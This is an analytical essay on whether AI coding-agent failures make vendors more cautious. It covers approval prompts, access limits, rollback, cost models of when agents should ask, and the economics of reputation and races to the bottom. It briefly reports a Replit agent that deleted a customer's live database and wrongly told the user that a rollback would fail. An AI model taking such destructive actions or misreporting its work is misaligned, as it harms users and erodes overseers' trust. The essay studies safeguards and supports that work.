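# Whether costly AI agent failures push vendors back toward caution

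## What counts as a vendor becoming more cautious

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or calling other software. For example, an agent can open a spreadsheet and change it, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but notes that researchers have not agreed on one. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the agent actions Anthropic sampled on its interface for outside developers. A vendor is a company that sells an agent, the model inside it, or the platform it acts on.

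In July 2025, Fortune reported that a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps, had deleted a customer's live database, and that Replit's chief executive had responded with a list of new safeguards. Whether failures like this make vendors more cautious, and for how long, depends partly on what counts as caution.

### A short coding task

Suppose Ruth runs a booking website for a sailing school. Some customers have signed up twice, so she asks a coding agent to merge the duplicate accounts. The agent reads her code, writes a script, and reaches a step that empties the customer table and refills it from a cleaned list.

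Ruth's site has two databases. The development database holds forty made-up customers for building and testing, and the production database holds the real customers and their bookings. If the refill fails on the development database, she can invent forty more customers, but a failure on the production database loses the school's summer bookings. Emptying a table is a destructive action, one that deletes or overwrites something and may be impossible to undo.

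The same script may be harmless or ruinous depending on where it runs. Replit's *Development and production* explains that the development and production databases on its platform share a variable name. The name refers to one database when the code runs in the editor and to the other when it runs in the published app.

Before that step, the agent may pause and show Ruth a prompt asking her to approve the action. Under an auto-approve setting, it goes ahead without asking. Products also offer settings between these two. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. A looser mode allows edits and common file commands without asking, including deletions inside the working folder. In "auto mode", a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. Recent versions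 of Claude Code start most interactive sessions in auto mode, so the assumption that agents ask by default is out of date.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that how much an agent does without its user is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They rank agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action still has low autonomy. A vendor can therefore make an agent more cautious without making it less capable. Likewise, a better model does not by itself explain why a vendor removed prompts for user approval.

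### Why vendors want fewer interruptions

An agent that asks permission before writing each file will stop and wait whenever the user is away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as a reason for the new mode, describing constant asking as a safe default that prevented users from starting a large task and leaving it alone.

Permission prompts also become less effective with repetition, because someone who has clicked "allow" sixty times reads the next request less carefully. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and lists it, along with lost productivity, among the drawbacks of asking about every command.

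Vendors also have a commercial reason to let agents run with fewer interruptions. When Anthropic switched Claude Code to auto mode by default, its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), told customers that business users of the mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for review. The figure does not isolate the mode's effect, because busier programmers may be likelier to switch it on, but it can help sell the product. Anthropic also noted that models made for long tasks become more practical to leave running for hours. A vendor selling such a model has little reason to make its agents stop often.

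Vendors also have a safety reason to cut approval prompts, since irritated users may switch off every check at once. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting nicknamed "yolo" that removes both the prompts and the sandbox, the walled-off area in which the agent normally works. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* marks the setting as not recommended. A vendor that cuts prompts to keep people away from such a setting may sincerely see this as a precaution.

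### Two predictions about what follows a failure

Now suppose that the agent empties the production table, the refill fails, and Ruth's account of it spreads. According to one argument, the market then corrects the vendor. Users who lose data leave and warn others, buyers begin to ask what an agent can delete, and a vendor whose agent stops at the right moments wins customers. This requires only calibrated asking, which means asking when the expected loss avoided outweighs the burden of interrupting the user, rather than before every action. Ruth would welcome a prompt before the customer table disappears but resent one before the agent renames a test file. If the argument is right, caution rises after a costly failure and stays up because it wins customers.

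The opposing argument is that buyers cannot easily judge safety. Ruth notices every prompt but not the deletion that a safeguard prevented, and she has no good way to compare two agents on rare accidents. A vendor that cuts safeguards therefore looks faster to her and no less safe. This leads to a race to the bottom, in which each vendor cuts safety because rivals that cut it gain customers or time. If the market for agents works this way, vendors become more cautious while a failure is in the news and less cautious afterwards.

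Both arguments are compatible with a vendor apologizing and adding a safeguard in the first weeks after a failure, so that response is little evidence for either. The arguments differ on what users will have months later.

A fall in the number of prompts doesn't show whether a vendor has become more cautious either, because calibrated asking and a race to the bottom would both remove most prompts about harmless steps. Better evidence is whether the agent still asks before destructive actions. Codex, for example, usually edits files in the working folder without asking, but OpenAI requires approval for any call to a connected app that the app labels as destructive. This protection depends on the app's maker having applied the label.

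### Five forms of caution

After Ruth's loss her vendor could add an approval prompt, but it has other choices, and they protect her against different things.

Asking means the agent pauses for the user before it acts. The vendor could make the agent show Ruth the command that empties the customer table and wait for her answer. How well this protects against a mistake depends on how much attention she is paying and how well she can read the command.

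Access limits restrict what the agent can reach, whether or not anyone is watching. The vendor could give the agent a password that opens only the development database, and the same command would then fail on the production database. OpenAI separates access limits from approval rules in Codex, where the "sandbox mode" sets what the agent can technically do and the "approval policy" sets when it must stop and ask. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its glossary, where an agent that pauses often for approval has low autonomy, while its "action space" is whatever its tools and permissions let it reach. A limit may cover less than its name suggests. Replit tells users that its agent cannot modify the production database, but when a user publishes an app, structural changes that the agent made to the development database, including deleted tables,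 carry over to production.

Recovery makes damage reversible. The vendor could copy Ruth's database every hour, or hold deleted tables for a week before erasing them. Replit lets users return a development database to an earlier checkpoint in the agent's work. OpenAI advises Codex users to save versions of their code often so that they can roll back in small steps. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the work to the user, so it is weaker evidence of a cautious vendor than a feature that works automatically. Recovery also cannot undo everything. If the emptied table triggers three hundred cancellation emails, customers will still have received them after the bookings are restored.

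Model restraint is caution trained into the model, so that it avoids destructive or unrequested actions. The company that makes Ruth's model could train it on similar jobs until it copies a table before changing it, even if nobody tells it to. This form of caution can overlap with asking. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, so the training counts as model restraint and the resulting questions count as asking. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* cautions that training shapes what a model tends to do, but not what it is able to do.

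Release restraint means delaying, pausing or cancelling training or a product. For example, Ruth's vendor might delay a launch by two months because testing showed that its next agent empties tables more often than the current one. Anthropic cites its own decision not to ship Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because it judged the model capable of too much damage.

An automated reviewer such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode does not fit neatly into any of the five. It blocks some actions, as an access limit does, but it works by judgement and can be wrong, as a trained model can. It makes most sense to record the switch from user to reviewer as less asking the user, and to examine separately how well the reviewer does the job it took over, because calling the switch more or less cautious at the outset would assume the answer.

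Vendors can add one form of caution while cutting another, and may do so on purpose. In October 2025 Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing features for Claude Code, which the company presents as a way to reduce permission prompts. Its engineers argue more generally that strict limits on what an agent can access let a vendor relax oversight. After such a trade, Ruth's agent cannot touch files outside its folder, and it asks her less often about the files inside. She is less likely to lose files outside the folder but may be more likely to lose files in it.

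A single score for caution would hide this, and it would need weights that nobody has. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Asking and model restraint mostly lower the likelihood. Access limits mostly cap the damage, and recovery shortens how long it lasts. It therefore makes more sense to judge changes in each form of caution separately.

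Caution also has to be judged separately for each company. Ruth may have bought her agent from one firm, which rents the model from a second and runs on the platform of a third. The platform owner is best placed to separate the databases, and only the model's maker can retrain the model. Customers can become more cautious too. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) explains how businesses can limit an agent's autonomy, contain its failures and recover from them. Businesses could follow this advice while their vendors change nothing.

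### Four tests for a change

Whether a change followed a failure depends on the day users received it, which may be well after the day an executive promised it. Fortune reported Replit's chief executive as saying that separate databases were rolling out and a planning-only mode was still in development, so the two changes need separate dates.

If a vendor had already planned a change, the change is weak evidence that the accident altered the vendor's course. If Ruth's vendor ships separate databases four days after her post, its engineers had probably begun earlier, and the failure at most sped up their work. Old roadmaps, trial versions and release notes can reveal such plans, although the vendor may not have published them all. A planned change can still be a sign of caution, because the vendor may have built it for fear of such an accident.

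*Did it reach the default setting?* The default is what users get if they change nothing. If the vendor adds a switch marked "protect production" but leaves it off, people who never open the settings menu, probably including Ruth, gain nothing. One product can have different defaults for different customers, so an answer to this test has to name the customers it covers. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it started with individual and team plans, left enterprise customers to opt in for the time being, and let users who had already set another mode keep it. The test also applies when a vendor becomes less cautious, since auto mode was optional before it became the default.

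*Did it survive the next product release?* An update can remove a safeguard, add exceptions to it, or make it optional. Ruth's vendor might require approval for every deletion in March and exempt "temporary" tables in May. A safeguard can also survive in a different form. If the vendor drops the approval prompt because the agent can no longer reach the production database, the agent asks less often, but the data may be just as well protected. This test can't be applied to a change until a later release has come out.

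A new safeguard fits the argument that the market corrects vendors if it is on by default and remains after the next release. If it stays optional, or is weakened within a version or two, it fits the race to the bottom better. Even if the change passes all four tests, its cause would still be uncertain, because a lawsuit, a regulator or embarrassment among the engineers could produce the same sequence of events as lost customers.

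### What each kind of evidence can show

Economists can use theory to work out when buyers' reactions are strong enough to keep vendors careful, based on factors such as how quickly customers hear of a failure and how easily they can switch, but theory alone can't establish that those conditions hold for AI agents.

Case reports give dates and vendors' promises. They often rely on the user's posts and on the agent's own explanation, which is unreliable. In the Replit case, the agent wrongly told its user that a rollback would not work. Case reports also omit failures that nobody publicised.

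Records of deployed products, such as settings pages and release notes, show what a vendor shipped. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the technical and safety features of deployed agents, with eligibility for inclusion assessed as of 31 December 2025. Comparing records from different dates can show that a default changed, but seldom why. Vendors' usage data show what people do with the settings, but these data have limits. Anthropic notes that its own data cover one provider, that many of the strongest findings come from a single product used mostly for programming, and that it cannot see whether a customer's staff check the work later.

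Experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by giving two groups the same agent with different prompts, and surveys can measure what buyers say they would pay to avoid a deletion. In both, participants have little of their own at stake. The paid testers in Anthropic's 2026 study of approval prompts had less to lose than Ruth because they worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects.

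Researchers can follow sales and prices for years after an air crash or a car recall, but AI agents have not been on the market long enough for that. How well findings from those industries apply to agents depends on whether buyers of agents learn about deletions as readily as passengers learn about crashes.

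## Why buyers might reward an agent that asks at the right moments

Buyers will push vendors toward caution only if an agent that asks at the right moments leaves its users better off than one that never asks or always asks, and if its vendor earns more, or loses less, by selling it. Users benefit from such an agent across a wide range of plausible numbers, but vendors benefit from selling it only under certain market conditions, which the market for agents partly meets.

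### When a question is worth asking

Suppose again that Ruth's agent is about to empty the customer table. Let p be the chance that this is a mistake and L the loss if the mistake goes ahead. If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is p × L. If it asks, Ruth gives up time and attention worth c, and she catches a mistake with probability d. She misses the rest, so asking has an expected cost of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is therefore cheaper when

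p × d × L > c

The left side is the expected loss that the question prevents. If Ruth approves the action without reading the prompt, d is zero and the question prevents nothing, however dangerous the action. The rule also assumes that she never refuses a correct action. If she sometimes does, c should also include the loss from the delay.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described a similar rule in LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was middling, and went ahead if it was high. The two cut-off points depended on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. Horvitz showed that the less harm a wrong action does, the less certain the program needs to be before acting. A wrong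 guess by LookOut put an unwanted calendar on the screen, so it could guess fairly often. An agent needs to be more certain before acting on a guess about the customer table, because a wrong one could lose a summer's bookings.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to agents built on language models. Their agent estimates what the user might want, simulates the possible answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement in its final choice outweighs the burden of asking. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, against methods that included asking until the model's confidence passed a hand-tuned threshold. The new method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

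Confidence alone is a poor guide to when an agent should ask, because it leaves out the stakes. If Ruth's agent is 80% sure what to call a test file, it should go ahead, because she can rename the file in seconds. But it should ask before emptying the customer table, even if it is 99% sure.

Dong and colleagues' method relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which is risky for destructive actions. If Ruth's agent mistakes the database it is connected to for the development database, it will set p near zero exactly when she needs it to ask. A vendor can reduce this problem by estimating p from past records for a whole class of actions, such as emptying tables, and making the agent ask before every action in that class.

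A question also causes more delay when one person oversees several agents, because answering it holds up the answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this with separate costs for interrupting the person, for answering, and for each period that a task stays unfinished. They prove that no ranking of questions that considers each agent separately gives the best result. Their own policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask.

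In the same model, an agent that has other work to do may do better by asking early, because the person can answer while it carries on. Ruth's agent could ask about the customer table while it wrote the rest of the script. An agent can also look for the answer itself, and Ruth's could check which database it was connected to before asking her. However, Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, which leaves out the effect of asking a tired user too often.

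### A worked example

In an illustrative example, an agent performs 1,000 actions for a user. Ten are risky, and each has a 1% chance of an error that causes a $20,000 loss. The other 990 are harmless. Each question takes $1 worth of the user's time and attention. The user catches 70% of errors if the agent asks only about the risky actions, but 30% if it asks about every action.

| When the agent asks | Cost of questions | Expected loss from errors | Total |
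|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Before all 1,000 actions | $1,000 | $1,400 | $2,400 |
| Before the 10 risky actions | $10 | $600 | $610 |

On these numbers, asking every time is worse than never asking, because fatigue makes users catch fewer errors. If they still caught 70% of errors after a thousand questions, asking every time would cost $1,600. It would be better than never asking as long as they caught more than half.

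The 990 questions about harmless actions therefore take up $990 of the user's time and add $800 in expected losses, because they make the user less attentive to the ten questions that matter. Each harmless question costs the user about $1.81. A vendor that removes these questions saves its users time and makes the remaining questions more effective.

Each question about a risky action costs $1 and prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.7 × $20,000, or $140. The vendor does not need precise estimates, because asking would save more than it costs even if users caught only one error in a hundred.

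The agent's ability to tell which ten actions are risky matters much more. If the agent recognised only five of them, the total would rise from $610 to $1,305. A vendor that wants its agent to ask at the right moments should therefore put most of its effort into recognising destructive actions, and less into estimating the exact value of a user's time.

### When recovery can replace asking

Suppose the platform adds a rollback feature that restores a damaged database within minutes, cutting the loss from an error to $100. Never asking then costs $10 per 1,000 actions. Asking before the ten risky actions costs $13, with $10 for the questions and $3 for the errors that users miss. Each question prevents 70 cents of expected loss but costs a dollar. With the other figures unchanged, asking pays only if an error would cost more than about $143.

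Rollback can therefore replace asking. The user with rollback and no prompts has an expected cost of $10, compared with $610 for the user with well-chosen prompts and no rollback. If a vendor adds dependable rollback and then stops asking before deletions, its users may be safer than before. Fewer prompts before destructive actions show that a vendor has become less cautious only where those actions are still hard to reverse.

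Rollback has to be very dependable for this to hold. Suppose a failed restoration brings back the full $20,000 loss. Asking before the ten risky actions then becomes worthwhile again if restoration fails more than about once in 460 attempts. A vendor that has never tested its backups on a large database has little basis for claiming that level of reliability. If the agent can delete the backups along with the database, one mistake can destroy both, so this kind of recovery also needs an access limit that keeps the agent away from the backups.

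Rollback also doesn't reduce L for actions that send messages, spend money or publish private data, so the agent should still ask before taking them.

### What a vendor stands to lose

Ruth bears the $20,000 loss. Her vendor is harmed only if the failure also leads to something like lost customers, a lawsuit or a fine. The argument that the market corrects vendors depends on the threat of losing customers, and economists have studied when that threat is strong enough to change what vendors do.

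Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, consider a seller that promises high quality to buyers who cannot check it before they pay. The seller can save money by delivering something worse. To isolate the effect of reputation, Klein and Leffler assume that no court will enforce the promise, so buyers can respond only by never buying from that seller again. They also assume that every buyer hears about the cheating at once, which makes the threat of losing customers as strong as possible.

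Even then, the threat fails if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because the seller earns no profit on future sales and loses nothing when buyers leave. Klein and Leffler conclude that a seller will keep its promise only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain from breaking it. Buyers who want quality therefore have to pay somewhat more than it costs to produce.

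Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reaches a similar conclusion and treats the extra profit as the return on building a good reputation. His earlier working paper, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives a formula for the price:

price = cost of high quality + r × (cost of high quality − cost of minimum quality)

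Here r is the interest rate over the time between purchases. Suppose a careful agent costs its vendor $50 a month per customer and a careless one costs $30. At an interest rate of 1% a month, the vendor needs a profit of 20 cents a month per customer to stay careful, because a steady 20 cents a month is worth $20 today, the same amount the vendor would save by being careless for one month.

A vendor needs a higher profit to stay careful if buyers are slow to notice carelessness. Shapiro shows that long delays, infrequent purchases and qualities that buyers may fail to detect even after purchase, such as safety features, all act like a higher r. If a month of carelessness had only a 1% chance of coming to light, the vendor would need a profit of $20 a month to stay careful, and its price would rise from $50.20 to $70. Customers would have to pay that premium for a difference most of them had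 never seen. Even when buyers do find out, the reward for care comes late, which is why Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concludes that reputation can work only imperfectly.

A vendor deciding on a single safeguard faces a simpler version of the same choice. Suppose the safeguard costs k. It pays for itself through reputation when

reduction in the chance of a failure × chance that the failure becomes public and the vendor gets the blame × business then lost > k

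Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a serious failure by 30 percentage points, for example from 40% to 10%. A failure that the public blamed on the vendor would cost it $10 million in business. If the chance of public blame is 50%, the safeguard saves an expected $1.5 million, so the vendor loses money by building it. At 90%, it saves an expected $2.7 million and is worth building. The break-even point is about 67%, which is harder to reach than it sounds because the failure has to become public and the public has to blame the right company. If the failure has a 70% chance of becoming public, and the public then has a 70% chance of blaming the right company, the chance that the vendor is blamed is only 49%.

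This condition leaves out the users' losses. If the failure would cost users $15 million in total, the $2 million safeguard would prevent an expected $4.5 million of harm, but a vendor that cared only about profit would not build it at a 50% chance of blame. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accept that companies have a reason to invest in safety when buyers know how safe a product is and respond to it. But they expect companies to underinvest where the harm falls on people who are not their customers. The families who booked sailing lessons never chose Ruth's agent and cannot punish its vendor by switching. Askell and colleagues also list liability law, regulation and the wish to avoid harm as reasons for care, any of which could make the safeguard worth building when reputation alone does not.

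### Whether the market for agents meets the conditions

The reputation argument holds only if customers buy repeatedly, can trace failures to a vendor, and can easily switch to another product. It applies to asking at the right moments only if users also notice good questions.

Repeat purchase is the easiest of these conditions to meet. Customers commonly pay for agents by subscription or by use, so a vendor that loses a customer loses future payments. That threat is weaker for a vendor that doesn't expect to be around for long. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale, no profit margin will keep it honest, because it has no later sales to lose. A start-up about to run out of money is close to that position.

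Fast growth can strengthen or weaken a vendor's incentive to stay honest. A growing vendor has more future sales to protect, and Klein and Leffler find that a smaller profit margin is enough to keep it honest. But they also note that cheating becomes more profitable when new buyers who don't know about past failures keep arriving. A vendor that sells below cost to win customers has no current profit to lose, so only the profits it hopes to make later can deter it from cheating.

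Tracing a failure to a vendor is harder, because the companies behind Ruth's agent, its model and its hosting platform can each plausibly blame another. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know which firm supplied what they bought. Without that knowledge, they argue, every firm in the industry bears the cost of poor quality, so each lets its own quality slip. If people who read Ruth's post come to distrust AI agents in general, careful vendors lose sales along with hers. A detailed log of the agent's commands would help her show what happened, but the vendor usually decides what the log contains.

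Approval prompts can also shift blame onto the user. If Ruth clicked "allow" before the table disappeared, her vendor can argue that she authorized the deletion, even if it was her sixtieth prompt that morning and she did not read it. This gives vendors a reason to ask for approval other than preventing losses. Shifting blame can also discourage vendors from adding better safeguards. If routine prompts lowered the vendor's chance of public blame from 90% to 50%, the $2 million safeguard in the example would no longer pay for itself.

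Switching costs depend on what the vendor sells. If Ruth keeps her code in ordinary files on her own computer, she can probably try another coding agent in an afternoon. If one company supplies the agent, the hosting and the database, she has to move a live website. In the worked example, switching from an agent that never asks to one that asks before the ten risky actions saves an expected $1,390 per 1,000 actions. At 1,000 actions a month, a move that costs $5,000 pays for itself in about four months. Ruth would need to believe that the new agent asked about the right actions, and it might use the same model as the old one.

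When switching is easy, users can leave an annoying agent as readily as a dangerous one, and many more users will be annoyed than harmed. About 90% of users who ran 1,000 actions with the agent that never asks would see no error.

In a company, the person who chooses the agent may also not be the person who bears the loss from its mistakes. A programmer puts up with the agent's interruptions, but the employer bears most of the loss if it deletes a database. Programmers who choose their own tools may reasonably care more about the interruptions.

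Some evidence suggests that users notice well-timed questions. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checks during a long task to minimize the user's total time. It weighs the time each check takes against the time needed to find an error later, correct it and redo the work. They then had 48 people supervise simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game, each trying both the model's intermediate checks and a single check at the end. Thirty-nine preferred the intermediate checks, which also reduced the average time per task by 13.54%. In a smaller preliminary study, one participant said that having to check every step would be worse than doing the job alone.

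These participants could see unusually easily that an early check saved them work, because the simulated tasks contained deliberate errors and they could compare the two designs directly. Ruth would have much less evidence. If each action had a 1% chance of error and she had a 70% chance of catching it, only about one question in 143 would prevent a mistake, and she might well conclude that the questions were pointless.

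Buyers may be able to reward careful vendors without judging the agent's questions. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) studies markets where people judge quality only imperfectly, even after using a product. Firms with better products still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. For agents, this would work better for failures that users can recognize and describe, such as a missing database, than for a few wrong entries in a booking table, which Ruth might not find for months or might blame on her own typing.

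A vendor can also make a good question easier to recognize. Ruth learns almost nothing from a prompt that reads "Allow this command?" She has a better chance of catching a mistake if the prompt includes the name of the production database and the fact that the command will delete 1,240 customer records. She can then also see why the agent stopped, even when she answers yes.

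## Why competition can erode safety that buyers cannot see

To choose between two agents, Ruth would need to know how often each one makes a destructive mistake, but a clear prompt can show her only that an agent is careful about one command. Economists have long studied markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Competition in these markets can drive out the better product even when buyers would gladly pay for it.

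### From used cars to agents

George Akerlof described the problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Owners know whether their car is sound or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one, but buyers cannot tell, so they offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of the best cars find that price too low and keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers lower their offers, and owners of fairly good cars withdraw too.

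In Akerlof's numerical example, buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at any price p, owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them. If quality is spread evenly, those cars are worth p/2 to their owners on average, and therefore ¾p to buyers. Buyers won't pay p for cars worth ¾p to them, so no cars are sold.

How far this applies to agents depends on what buyers can learn by using them. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) called qualities that people discover through use, such as the taste of a new coffee, "experience" qualities. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added "credence" qualities, which stay unclear even after use. For example, a driver may never find out whether the part a garage replaced was faulty.

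An agent's safety falls between the two. If Ruth's agent empties her customer table, she finds out as soon as the bookings page fails. If it copies customers' phone numbers into a file that outsiders can open, she may never know. Even when she notices a failure, she learns little about how often such failures happen.

### How little a year of use reveals

Suppose a small software company runs 6,000 tasks a year on an agent, and that a careless agent fails destructively once in 10,000 tasks and a careful one once in 50,000. The chance of a year without a destructive failure is (1 − failure rate)^6,000, or about 55% for the careless agent and 89% for the careful one. More than half of the careless vendor's customers would therefore see no destructive failure all year.

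The company learns about approval prompts much faster than about destructive failures. If the agent asks for approval in one task out of ten, the company answers 600 prompts a year, or more than two every working day. It can expect 0.6 destructive failures a year from the careless agent.

Suppose the company starts by thinking that its agent is equally likely to be careful or careless. The table shows how much the company can learn from consecutive years without a failure.

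| Years without a failure | Chance with the careless agent | Chance with the careful agent | Confidence that the agent is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 89% | 62% |
| 2 | 30% | 79% | 72% |
| 5 | 5% | 55% | 92% |

Reaching 95% confidence would take a little over six years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

News stories are of limited help because they reveal the number of failures but not the number of tasks. A careful vendor with 10,000 such customers would cause about 1,200 destructive failures a year, while a careless vendor with 1,000 would cause about 600. Someone who counted stories would conclude that the careful vendor was twice as dangerous.

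The vendor is better placed than a buyer to estimate the failure rate, because it can pool reports from all its customers and knows how many tasks they ran. But it may still misjudge how safe its agent is. Askell and colleagues point out that failures of neural networks are hard to predict, and that an overconfident AI company will spend too little on safety without meaning to.

### What careful vendors can charge

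If a destructive failure costs $20,000, as in the earlier example, the software company can expect to lose $12,000 a year with the careless agent and $2,400 with the careful one. It should be willing to pay up to $9,600 a year more for the careful agent. But if half the vendors are careful and the company cannot tell which, it will pay at most $4,800 a year more than it would for an agent it knows to be careless.

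Now suppose that care costs the vendor $6,000 a year per customer. A careful vendor loses $1,200 a year on each customer, so it cuts its precautions or leaves the market. Once buyers expect only careless agents, they stop paying extra. Buyers and vendors then miss out on $3,600 a year per customer that they could have shared.

The incentive to cut care is stronger for agents than for used cars because a vendor chooses how careful its agent is and can change that with an update, while the owner of a used car mostly sells it as it is. Even if the extra $4,800 exceeded the cost of care, the vendor would stay careful only if cutting care threatened its later profits, as Klein and Leffler described.

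Akerlof also discussed remedies, including guarantees and brand names. Suppose a vendor promised to refund the full $20,000 after any destructive failure. The promise would cost a careful vendor $2,400 a year per customer and a careless one $12,000, so the careless vendor could not offer it at the same price. Buyers would learn something about safety from the contract before anything went wrong. Claims would be difficult to prove, however, because the vendor would want evidence that its agent caused the loss, and the customer might have approved the command, misconfigured the database or kept no backup.

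### Why vendors may follow one another down

A vendor may gain little from being careful when buyers cannot see how safe its product is. Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued in a 2019 paper that a careful vendor may also lose its place in the market.

The first problem is that buyers have limited information. Passengers cannot judge the safety of aviation software, and most buyers will be no better at judging the safety of a complex AI model. Buyers could wait and count the failures after release, but that exposes them and others to harm in the meantime, some of it irreversible. Vendors have even less incentive to invest in safety when the harm falls on people who are not their customers.

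Askell and colleagues then consider speed. Testing takes time and money, and a company that releases first may gain a lasting advantage. It can sign up customers who later find it hard to leave, and secure scarce data, hardware and researchers before its rivals do. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, the others expect to fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs.

When all companies cut back on testing, they end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that they had all kept testing. Such problems can be good for the public. In a price war, for example, companies would be better off if they all kept prices high, but customers gain because they don't. When companies compete by cutting back on safety, however, customers and bystanders bear much of the harm.

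The size of the first-mover advantage matters a lot. Suppose two vendors each decide whether to spend two extra months testing an agent, with these illustrative profits in millions of dollars.

| What the vendors do | Strong first-mover advantage | Weak first-mover advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 10 each | 10 each |
| Neither tests | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one tests | 3 for the tester, 13 for its rival | 5 for the tester, 9 for its rival |

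With a strong advantage, each vendor earns $3 million more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip them and earn $6 million instead of $10 million.

With a weak advantage, testing is the better choice if the rival also tests. Let p be the probability that a vendor gives to its rival testing. By the rule that Askell and colleagues use, the vendor should test when its expected profit from doing so is higher:

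10p + 5(1 − p) > 9p + 6(1 − p)

This holds when p is above one half. Vendors will both test if they trust each other enough, but will both skip testing if each expects the other to skip it. Askell and colleagues therefore argue that cooperation is easier when companies trust each other more, gain more from cooperating, lose less by cooperating alone, gain less from exploiting a cautious rival, and face a worse outcome when no company cooperates. They also expect cooperation to be easier when companies interact repeatedly, as agent vendors do with each release, because companies can then build trust and respond to betrayals.

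Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of being first may not exist in AI, and that later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They cite work arguing that late entrants often do better. They write that a race to the bottom is less likely if being first is worth little, and they present their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic cases in which the advantage is at least moderate.

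The advantage of releasing an agent first probably depends on the switching costs described earlier. A vendor that sells only a coding agent gains little by reaching a programmer two months early, but one that also supplies her hosting and database gains more. The pressure to skip testing should therefore be strongest for vendors whose platforms hold customers' live data.

Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which profit from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Companies can compete on speed and still make safe products if they have to pay for the failures they could have prevented.

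### When accidents do cost the seller money

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which those costs do reach some sellers. One company, the provider, supplies an AI model to several competing firms, which use it in their own products. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The same structure fits coding-agent vendors that rent the same underlying model.

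The companies act in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safe.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

Only the firms pay for accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. The provider gains from safety indirectly, because firms will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble. Each unit a firm sells costs it

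a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects that the provider's general data help less with the firm's particular task. The number b sets how expensive accidents are for the firm, β sets how quickly extra data reduce them, and a covers all other costs.

In this model, competition makes firms spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Taking those customers raises the firm's profit without adding customers to the industry. With five firms, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the formulas put each firm's target for safety data about 53% above the level that maximizes joint profit.

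Firms above that level may still spend too little. Tsoy also calculates the investment that would maximize "market welfare", which is the companies' profits plus consumers' benefit from the products. Firms exceed this higher level only if competition is intense, and with two firms they never do. Market welfare leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers, so the right level of safety may be higher still.

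More competition does not always make products safer. Each additional firm leaves the others with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety work, so each firm aims for a lower level of safety. The provider that supplies these firms has reason to invest more in safety as their number grows, because its work benefits all of them. With enough firms, it may invest so much that they do no safety work of their own.

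The provider may still invest too little, because each firm keeps part of the benefit when it bargains over the fee. Suppose the provider captures half the benefit, charges by subscription and has a ρ of 0.5. If the firms also do some safety work themselves, the formulas imply that the provider collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximize joint profit. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more data, but each negotiates alone and none wants to fund an improvement that its rivals will share.

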